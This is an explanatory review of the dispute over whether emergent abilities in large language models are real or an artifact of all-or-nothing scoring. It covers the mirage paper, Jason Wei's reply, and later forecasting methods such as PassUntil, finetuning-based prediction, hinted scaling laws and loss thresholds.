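# Replies to the claim that emergent abilities of language models are a measurement artifact

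## What was the measurement-artifact claim, and how did Jason Wei answer it?

Emergent abilities of large language models are skills that small models lack and larger models have, and that nobody could have predicted from the small models' results. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a digit) in a large body of text. Developers have improved these models largely by using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training text and more computation. Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text, falls smoothly as models grow, and researchers have traced that curve over more than seven orders of magnitude. But on some tasks, models of many sizes do no better than guessing, and then at some larger size the score climbs steeply.

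Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether these jumps come from the models or from how people score them. The answer matters for forecasting and also for safety, because it is hard to prepare for a dangerous skill that smaller models show no sign of.

### The 2022 definition

The usual evidence in this debate is a scaling curve, a plot of performance against model size, training compute or pretraining loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones does not predict it. On a scaling curve for such an ability, performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above random. Their examples, taken from earlier papers, include unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and passing exams across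 57 subjects.

Arithmetic is the best-known case. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues described the accuracy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family, on three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) identified two properties in the definition of emergent abilities. The first is sharpness, meaning that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once. The second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody can tell beforehand at what model size this will happen. A change can be sharp but predictable, as when water freezes abruptly at a known temperature. An objection to one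 property may therefore not apply to the other, and several replies to the paper address only one of them.

### How a smooth loss can produce a jump

Researchers usually score arithmetic by exact match, which gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this rule can make steady improvement look sudden, and they built a small mathematical model to show how.

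Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law in its number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with constants c > 0 and α < 0.

The power law is only for illustration, and another smooth decline would serve. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Turning that around gives the model's chance of getting one token right:

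p = exp(−loss).

Now take an answer that is L tokens long. If success on each token is independent of success on the others, the chance of getting all of them right is the product of the separate chances:

exact match ≈ p^L.

The alternative score is token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to change to turn the model's answer into the right one. Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so on average:

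token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p).

For a five-token answer the two scores behave like this:

| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Exact match (p^5) | Token edit distance (5(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Edit distance falls linearly as p rises. Exact match, however, has a slope of 5p^4, so a small gain in p adds about seven times as much to the score at p = 0.98 as at p = 0.6. A plot of exact match therefore shows a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, even though p rises gradually.

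Small test sets make the flat stretch look even flatter. At p = 0.3, the chance of a fully correct five-token answer is about 0.002, so a model would score zero on a 100-question test nearly four times in five. Schaeffer and colleagues described this as a lack of resolution. They defined resolution as the smallest difference in success probability that an evaluation can detect, and set it at one divided by the number of test questions. As a third factor, they said that researchers test too few large models to see the shape of the climb.

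Multiple-choice questions don't require a model to get a sequence of tokens right, but the usual score for them is all or nothing. The model gets 1 if it puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score from 0 to 1, but barely changes the Brier score, which is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the truth.

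The model is rough, as its creators acknowledged. Token successes are not really independent, and the error rate varies with position in an answer. In an appendix, they call one step "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". They needed the model to match only the general shape of the published curves.

### Three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 and its instruction-trained variants, which outsiders could query, at sizes of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Exact-match scores jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement looked gradual. They also generated more test questions and scored the answers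 by exact match again. Every model, including the smallest, now scored above chance, and scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

This evidence includes no models between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap in which GPT-3's arithmetic improves sharply. A line between two distant points looks smooth whatever happens between them. The gap may also make the exact-match curve look more abrupt than it would with more models.

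For the second test they used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks assembled by about 450 researchers. They reasoned that if jumps came from the models, a task with a jump should show it under every reasonable metric. Their emergence score divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of cases that Wei had labeled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. But that percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps would appear under them whether or not the metrics caused the jumps.

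As a more direct check, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA, a Google model family, had shown jumps under the multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared. However, a Brier score can improve just because a model becomes less confident in its wrong answers, so the comparison with random guessing needs care.

In the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. The average error of small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs falls steadily as the networks grow. When the researchers instead counted the share of images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, a jump appeared. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved gradually on single images, but abruptly when the score required several in a row to be right. A metric can therefore create a jump, but only rescoring a particular language task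 can show whether the metric did so there.

Schaeffer and colleagues stated the claim more strongly in some places than in others. In the preprint's discussion section, they did not deny that language models can display emergent abilities, but argued that the previously reported ones were probably mirages. Elsewhere in the preprint, they called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they softened this to "possibly responsible for some" of the claimed cases and allowed that other abilities might really appear abruptly. Schaeffer was less guarded when speaking to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, for *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The narrow version of the claim survives most of the objections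 below, but the broad version does not.

### Wei's reply

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, answered in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei argued that someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is perhaps closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to help judge whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding that credit would be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine's 2024 report on the dispute, *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, draws the opposite conclusion from nearly the same example, saying that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34.

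Both intuitions are sound, because they serve different purposes. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with sums needs exact match, while someone asking whether something changed suddenly inside the model needs a score that gives credit for partial progress. Wei's point therefore affects how much the claim matters, not whether it is true.

The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on Windows on Theory, compares emergent abilities to an athlete's progress in training. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily, while the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period, and both changes are real. Many real tasks require a long series of steps that all have to be right. People often can't break such a task into simple, predictable parts until they have solved it, so even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, they may not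 be able to predict which new tasks it will manage.

Wei next argued that a smooth substitute for exact match would be very significant if it let researchers predict the exact-match score itself. He and his colleagues had tried something similar in 2022, on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped. In models of up to about 27 billion parameters, the loss on the correct answers was improving even while the scores stayed close to random, but this did not help them predict where the jump would come. In the post, Wei described the missing experiment, in which researchers would take the loss and exact-match scores of several small models, extrapolate the loss to a large one, and convert the result into an exact-match forecast. He had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this.

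Wei found a real weakness here. Schaeffer and colleagues called their edit-distance curves predictable, but they did not forecast a large model's exact-match score from small models alone. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a related complaint to Quanta Magazine, saying that the paper gives no way to tell which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

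Wei's most direct argument about sharpness concerns IPA transliteration, a task in which the model converts text out of the International Phonetic Alphabet. He pointed out that even the cross-entropy loss on this task has a large kink, whereas the Stanford derivation relies on the loss changing smoothly. If the loss itself bends sharply, exact match cannot be the whole cause of the jump. The example covers only one task in one model family, and the 2022 analysis had found the loss already improving before the kink. The example still counts against the claim that the metric is "wholly responsible" for the jump.

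Wei also showed plots of generation tasks under metrics that give some partial credit, where performance still rises sharply at the same threshold. These plots are weaker evidence than they seem, because a metric can give partial credit and still be far from linear. The partial-credit metrics in the 2022 analysis included BLEU and ROUGE, which count the word sequences that a model's text shares with reference answers. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated both and found that they too change steeply when the per-token error rate changes a little.

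Other critics had blamed the logarithmic horizontal axis that scaling plots usually have. Each step on this axis multiplies the model size, so a curve may look sharper than it would on a linear axis. Wei redrew the arithmetic plot with a linear axis, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible, though harder to read. He also defended the logarithmic axis because developers increase model size by multiples. Google's PaLM models, for example, went from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters.

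Another criticism was that the jump appears only because too few model sizes were tested. Nobody expects a model with 1,000,001 parameters to be far better than one with 1,000,000, so with enough sizes in between, the curve would be continuous. Wei agreed that this is reasonable in theory, but replied that the curve would still be flat below some threshold, so extrapolating from smaller models would not predict the rise. He noted that developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but that other behaviors can't be predicted even from models trained with half the compute.

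This answers the complaint about model sizes but not the complaint about resolution. Testing more sizes along a flat line adds no information, but using more test questions might, because the Stanford group found that the line was not flat when measured finely. In their model, a small network whose p rises from 0.3 to 0.4 goes from 0.2% to 1% on five-token answers, an improvement of about fourfold. A coarse test records both scores as zero.

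Wei's last examples include tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. He doubted that a new metric or plot would make such a curve smooth or predictable. The derivation supports him, because under p^L the exact-match score can fall only if p falls, so a drop in the score means that the larger models really were worse at the task, token by token. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, also hurts small models and helps large ones. In the 2022 paper the crossover came at around 100 billion parameters. The chain-of-thought result is less of a problem for the Stanford account, because Wei's own explanation is that small models cannot sustain a long chain of correct reasoning, which is much the same as p^L with reasoning steps in place of tokens.

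Wei conceded that some tasks that jump under exact match improve smoothly under another metric, and that some reported emergent abilities may be noise. The 2022 paper had warned that using exact match on long answers could make a build-up of small gains look like emergence. But he did not accept that such cases explain away the other reported emergent abilities.

### A later look at the Stanford figures

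In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) reexamined the Stanford plots and found them less convincing than the captions imply. They object, among other things, to measuring arithmetic by token edit distance. For example, 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but edit distance treats the answer as nearly right because only one token needs changing.

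The example shows that edit distance is a poor measure of whether a model can add. It weakens the measurement claim less, because that claim only requires the metric to track how many tokens are right. Still, it limits what a smooth curve can establish. The last digit of that sum needs only 7 + 7, with no carrying from another column, so a model could get partial credit for easy digits long before it had a general method for addition. The Stanford plots show a gradual increase in the number of correct digits, which may not be the same as the ability to add.

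Berti and colleagues also thought the BIG-Bench analysis was too strict. They said Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only when its emergence score passed 100. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which gives an emergence score of 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. They suggested that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably qualify too, but that range would still exclude their example. A looser cutoff would raise the count of metrics that show emergence, but it would not change the 92% figure, which comes from Wei's hand-labeled list. The rescoring of LaMDA, however, is weaker evidence than it first appears. According to the survey, it covered only three tasks, one of which showed no jump even under the original metric.

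Berti and colleagues' sharpest criticism is of the plots in which more test data supposedly makes the jumps vanish. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted exact match on a linear vertical axis when they showed the jumps, but on a logarithmic one when they reported that the jumps had gone. On the logarithmic axis, a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more room than a rise from 1% to 10%. Berti and colleagues argued that going from 10% to 100% is still a significant jump, and concluded that the jumps had not disappeared.

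This is fair as a point about sharpness, and it is consistent with the Stanford model, in which p^5 climbs from 0.08 to 0.90 in the table above. The curve still had a steep part after the extra data were added, but the data showed that the models to the left of it were already improving. A forecaster can extrapolate from that improvement if someone can measure very low success rates accurately, for instance by sampling many answers to each question.

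## Can the jump in exact-match scores be predicted from small models?

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues kept the pass-or-fail criterion and measured the pass rate more finely. They objected to smoother metrics because these reveal little about exact match, the score evaluators care about. The 2023 mirage paper had raised resolution by adding test questions, whereas Hu and colleagues kept the same questions and sampled many more answers to each.

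### PassUntil

A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by its probabilities, so repeated tries at one question give different answers. The method, PassUntil, draws answers one at a time, checks each, and stops once r of them have passed. If this takes K tries, the PassUntil score for the question is

PU = r/K.

PU is the maximum likelihood estimate of the model's chance of passing, the value that makes the observed run of passes and failures most probable. For example, two passes in 50,000 tries give a PU of 0.00004. An ordinary test can't measure a rate that small. HumanEval, a standard coding test, has 164 problems, so with one try at each, the lowest score above zero is about 0.006.

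The resolution has no limit in theory, but rare successes take a lot of computation to find. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 10,000 tries per question on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tasks. With r that small, the estimate is noisy and too high on average. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and sampling stops at the first pass, r/K (where K is the number of tries) averages about 0.007, because an occasional early pass gives a very high estimate.

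Lucky guesses can also obscure a very low success rate. In Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task, the model names a film from a string of emojis. Some titles are common words such as "it", which models of every size produced by chance at similar rates. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of 50 questions for this reason. They also removed 3 of 50 from Date Understanding because those questions contained the answer.

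### The task scaling law

A forecast also needs a formula for how PU grows with model size. Hu and colleagues started from the usual scaling law for loss, in which the loss on the i-th token of the answer is

loss_i = c_i N^(−α_i) + L_i,

where N is the number of parameters, c_i and α_i are positive constants, and L_i is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes. As in the Stanford model, the chance of a fully correct answer is the product of exp(−loss) over its tokens. Hu and colleagues then assumed that a strong enough model could solve the question, which makes every L_i roughly zero, and that the loss falls at the same rate α on every token. Writing c for the sum of the c_i gives the task scaling law:

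PU = exp(−cN^(−α)).

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

log(−log PU) = log c − α log N.

A forecaster can measure PU in several small models, plot log(−log PU) against log N, and extend the line to a larger model.

The derivation also assumes that one correct answer is much more probable than all the others. That is doubtful for code, where many different programs can pass the same test. The law therefore needs experimental support.

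A hypothetical example shows how scores that follow a steady law can appear to jump. Suppose PU is 0.0001 at 0.1 billion parameters and 0.01 at 1 billion. The negative natural logarithm of PU has halved, and under the law it halves again with every further tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | −ln PU | PU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1 billion (measured) | 4.6 | 0.01 |
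| 10 billion (forecast) | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| 100 billion (forecast) | 1.15 | 0.32 |

On an ordinary plot, this model family appears to answer no questions correctly up to 1 billion parameters, and then its score rises to about a third of the questions. The values in the middle column improve at a constant rate throughout.

### How good were the forecasts?

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models from scratch, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They used the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion parameters.

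They made the forecasts in two ways. The simpler one averages PU over the whole test and fits one line. The other fits a curve to each question and averages the forecasts, since easy questions may approach a PU of 1 while hard ones are still near zero. They forecast the loss on the reference answer instead for questions that the small models hardly ever passed, then converted it into PU using the relation between loss and PU on easier questions.

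| Task and training data | Actual PU at 2.4 billion | Forecast from one line (error) | Forecast question by question (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 0.05990 | 0.06550 (+9.3%) | 0.05987 (−0.05%) |
| HumanEval, code and text | 0.04279 | 0.05191 (+21.3%) | 0.04402 (+2.9%) |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.00346 | 0.00377 (+9.0%) | 0.00352 (+1.7%) |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.002608 | 0.002381 (−8.7%) | 0.003112 (+19.3%) |

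The 0.05% error cited in the abstract is the smallest of the four. The same procedure was off by about 19% on Emoji Movie, where the simpler fit was more accurate. Even so, most of the four are good forecasts of scores that a conventional test would barely detect.

The forecasts also cover a short distance, since the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model used in the fit. It still passed no more than 6% of the time on any task. The experiment shows that improvement along the flat part of the curve is real and fairly regular, but not that anyone could have forecast the steep part from there.

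### Accelerated emergence

Some tasks did not follow the law. Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in unnatural in-context learning. In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. These tasks use patterns unlikely to appear in training text, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!.

The task scaling law predicts a straight line when log(−log PU) is plotted against log N. On five of the eight tasks, the plot curved downward, so performance improved faster with model size than the law predicts. Hu and colleagues called this accelerated emergence. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never passed, so there were too few points to judge the curve's shape.

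A popular explanation for emergent abilities is that hard tasks need many reasoning steps, all of which must succeed. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the task scaling law, the resulting curve bends the opposite way from the observed one. They proposed instead that a large model may contain several circuits (parts of the network that each carry out a particular computation) and that the best circuit for the task determines the result.

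Another invented example shows why the two explanations differ. Processes A and B each follow the task scaling law, but A improves faster. The table gives −log PU, so lower is better.

| Relative model size | A | B | Both must succeed (A + B) | The better one is enough (smaller of A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

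If both processes must succeed, their probabilities multiply and their values of −log PU add up. With each tenfold increase in model size, the total falls to 30%, then 33%, then 37.5% of its previous value, so progress slows as B becomes the bottleneck. If the better process alone is enough, −log PU halves twice and then falls to a quarter of its previous value, because A has overtaken B. Multi-step reasoning can still make progress look like a jump on an ordinary plot, but it can't make progress faster than the law predicts.

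The evidence for the circuits is thin. Hu and colleagues fitted a curve based on two circuits to their data, and it matched better than the task scaling law. But a closer match is unsurprising, because the curve has four adjustable numbers instead of two and they had at most seven model sizes to fit. They did not look for the circuits inside the models, and they described their test as superficial. They also fitted these curves after measuring the scores and did not use them to predict anything.

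If the hypothesis is right, a circuit too weak to affect small models' scores could become dominant in a larger model, as A does in the table. Hu and colleagues raised this as a safety concern because a curve fitted to early progress would not predict the change.

### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast

PassUntil works only where random guessing almost never succeeds. On a question with four options, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement.

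Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that guessing is only part of the difficulty. Across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely the score on each question tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options, a step in calculating the usual score. Converting the result to right-or-wrong accuracy lowered the share further.

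The score is hard to forecast because it depends on the probability that models put on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.6. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options on each question, and these fluctuate as models grow. Errors in these forecasts don't necessarily cancel in an average, because a shift between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct one.

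The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the mirage paper, did not solve this problem. It tracked compute no better than the correct answer's share of the probability did, because both depend on how much probability the wrong options get. So even if a continuous metric removes a jump, the curve that remains may still be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who wrote the mirage paper, also co-wrote the study that found this.

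### Finetuning as an early signal

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for early signs of the jump in models that still scored at chance. They finetuned these models, training them further on examples of the task. The finetuned models began to beat chance at an earlier stage of pretraining than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and more finetuning data made this happen even earlier.

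They could therefore run the relationship backward. They finetuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data D, and found the pretraining loss E at which each set of results left the floor. To these they fitted

E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C,

and then reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters provided the check. On all four benchmarks, the forecast fell within 0.1 of the true loss at which improvement began.

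Snell and colleagues tested how early a forecast could succeed by removing the strongest checkpoints from the fit. They could predict the start of improvement from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) and 3.9 times less on GSM8K (school math problems). The figures were 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for a common-sense test. The GSM8K result is less reliable than it looks, because one forecast that used more compute narrowly missed.

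They also forecast that Meta's Llama 2 family would begin to solve APPS, a hard coding benchmark, at around 325 billion parameters. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. The method predicts the model size at which scores start to improve, but not how high they will go.

### How reliable are forecasts now?

The task scaling law has held up well once models score clearly above chance. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted the same formula with training compute in place of model size. They rescaled multiple-choice scores so that guessing counted as zero. They then forecast scores on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K.

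Six of the twelve benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the forecasts for those six were off by 0.5 to 3 points. So the total score may be fairly predictable even if results on individual questions are erratic. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted only models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their forecasts therefore begin after the ability has appeared and don't address the harder problem of predicting it beforehand.

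In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy, or jumped suddenly. Results also depended on experimental details. CommonsenseQA scores followed a regular scaling law in one study but changed irregularly with scale in another that used fewer answer options.

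That 39% is the share of tasks that fit one simple family of curves, so a more flexible method might do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one such method, a neural network that learns from the past progress of public models instead of using a fixed formula. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. An average over many tasks can still be low when the method badly misses a jump on one task.

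The strongest evidence that someone can forecast a jump comes from November 2026. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave small models varying amounts of help, so that even weak ones scored above zero. For some tests, they showed the model part of a worked solution. For others, they let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence the choice of each token. More help affected scores much as more compute did, which let them fit both together:

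accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃).

Here C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The full version also has an adjustable floor and ceiling. After fitting the formula to small models at every level of help, they set H to zero to forecast how a large model would perform without help.

The main test used Delphi, a series of models built for studying scale. On GSM8K, every Delphi model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the model trained with 10²³ scored 25.9%. Fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the target's compute, the hinted law predicted that score to within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across several model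 families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is very close to what Wei had asked for, a forecast of the exact-match score from small models. It also covers the jump, which PassUntil's test did not. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried repeated sampling too, treating extra attempts as a form of help. It generally beat the ordinary law but was less accurate than partial solutions. Sampling can also be very expensive. They estimate that one attempt at a British government cyberattack test costs $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model, so 50,000 attempts would cost at least $150 million.

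Predictions from small experiments are still fragile, however. The average Delphi error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when most sizes had only the original training run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found a similar problem with pretraining loss, which is supposed to be the predictable quantity. In models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they saw no scaling law until they had tried dozens of training settings at each size, and an accurate one took 256. Even then, separate estimates that agreed near the data diverged when extended far beyond it. They considered reliable scaling laws for task performance still missing.

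Hinted forecasts have so far been tested only on existing models, and Delphi was the only one of the five families built as a proper scaling series. The main comparison also left out cases where every model scored zero, so it gives little evidence about how often the method would predict a jump that doesn't happen. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every question, which may be hard to get for skills that current models lack.

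## Do the jumps survive continuous metrics?

If all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps, a continuous metric, which changes gradually with the model's probabilities, should remove them. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that it did on a few LaMDA tasks. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that the jumps remained on two large sets of exam questions. They also plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size.

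### Plotting scores against loss

Model size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exams because Meta used more training text and filtered it better. Pretraining loss reflects both model size and the amount of training text.

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and saved a copy of each for testing about every 43 billion tokens. They also did 28 shorter runs with models of 0.3 to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens. Every run used the same body of text, the same architecture and the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). They tested the models on 12 datasets, six in each language, ranging from reading comprehension to math problems.

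Models with equal pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. Equal pretraining loss did not guarantee this, because it is an average over all the training text, while the chance of a correct answer depends on the loss on that particular answer.

On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, the GSM8K math problems and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Models with 6 billion parameters stayed near chance on all four in the shorter runs, but the model of the same size trained on 3 trillion tokens did not, so parameter count alone can't explain when these abilities appear.

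The multiple-choice format also can't fully explain the flat stretch. RACE, a reading test, has a similar format to MMLU, but scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect this is because MMLU is harder, since it requires the model to know the answer already, while RACE supplies an article containing it.

They also found that most points in published figures for LLaMA's four sizes again fell on a shared curve. This supports the link between loss and performance, but it doesn't test the threshold because the figures covered only factual and common-sense questions.

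Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition. An ability is emergent, in their sense, if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. With scores rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, performance at loss L is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where η is the threshold and f rises as L falls.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. For a fixed amount of training text, loss follows the usual scaling law,

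L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N₀ and α are constants and L∞ is the part that no increase in size removes. Setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Suppose, for illustration, that N₀ is 0.1 billion, α is 0.25, L∞ is 1.7 and η is 2.2. The ability then appears at 1.6 billion parameters. If more training text lowers L∞ to 1.6, it appears at about 0.8 billion. The size threshold roughly halves while the loss threshold stays at 2.2, so a small model trained on more text can have an ability that a larger one lacks.

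### When a better Brier score is not progress

To test the measurement claim, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability began to rise only once the loss had passed the threshold, but the Brier score had been improving before that, which looks like the gradual progress Schaeffer and colleagues described.

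But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. Consider a model that ignores the question and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25. Its Brier score is

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

Another model, also no better than chance, always gives option A a probability of 1. It scores 0 when A is correct, a quarter of the time, and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. The first model's average Brier score is half that, 0.75, although both models answer a quarter of the questions correctly. In the experiment, the Brier score did not fall below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

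The flat stretch on MMLU is hard to explain by the scoring. If a model made the correct option 10% more likely than each of the others, that option's probability would be 1.1/4.1, or about 27%, instead of 25%. With 14,042 test questions, a difference that small would be detectable.

Du and colleagues made a similar objection to Xia and colleagues (2023), who measured the perplexity of the correct option. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it falls as a text becomes more probable to the model. Xia and colleagues found that the correct option's perplexity fell smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But the multiple-choice score also depends on the wrong options. Their perplexity was falling too, and it diverged from that of the correct option only near the end of training.

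Du and colleagues also reinterpreted the Brier scores that Schaeffer and colleagues had published for LaMDA. The smallest model's score on one task, matching Swahili proverbs to English ones, seemed too low, and they guessed that the scores had been divided by the number of options. Uniform guessing would then score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model would have beaten guessing. On this reading, the smooth curves show smaller models approaching the level of guessing, and the jump would remain. This is a hypothesis about how the scores were calculated, and it fails if they were not divided.

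### A late start, not a leap

The threshold result shows more convincingly that continuous metrics don't always reveal steady progress than that abilities appear suddenly. Once the loss falls below 2.2, scores rise gradually, so the curve bends but doesn't jump. Anyone extrapolating from the flat part would miss the later improvement, but a developer tracking scores during training would see it happen over many checkpoints.

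The agreement among the four datasets is also less striking than it seems, because one is a translation of another and the two exam collections resemble each other. Du and colleagues reported continuous metrics only for the exams. They used exact match on GSM8K, so the original objection still applies there. The forecasts from finetuned and hinted models suggest that models have some relevant skill before their ordinary GSM8K scores rise sharply.

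The 2.2 figure is not a general constant either. Loss depends on the text and the tokenizer, so the same number can mean different things in two model families. Du and colleagues suggested comparing families on a shared public text, with a correction for vocabulary size, but even that may not be enough. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) studied models that had been trained further to adapt them to a new language. Leaving English out of the additional text made no difference to perplexity in the new language, but it badly damaged the models' abilities in that language. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, models with equal loss had equal ability partly because the researchers kept the training text fixed.

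An average over all text can also hide a change in one skill. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, one character at a time. Its output changed from fragments to coherent words at a distinct point that was not visible in the loss curves. Gu and colleagues (2025), however, found transitions in validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training.

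These limits began to matter in practice in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's prediction of "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki added that he did not know what they would be, so even a developer who expects new abilities at a given loss may be unable to name them. Davidmanheim also pointed out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers perplexity per token and makes a direct comparison misleading.

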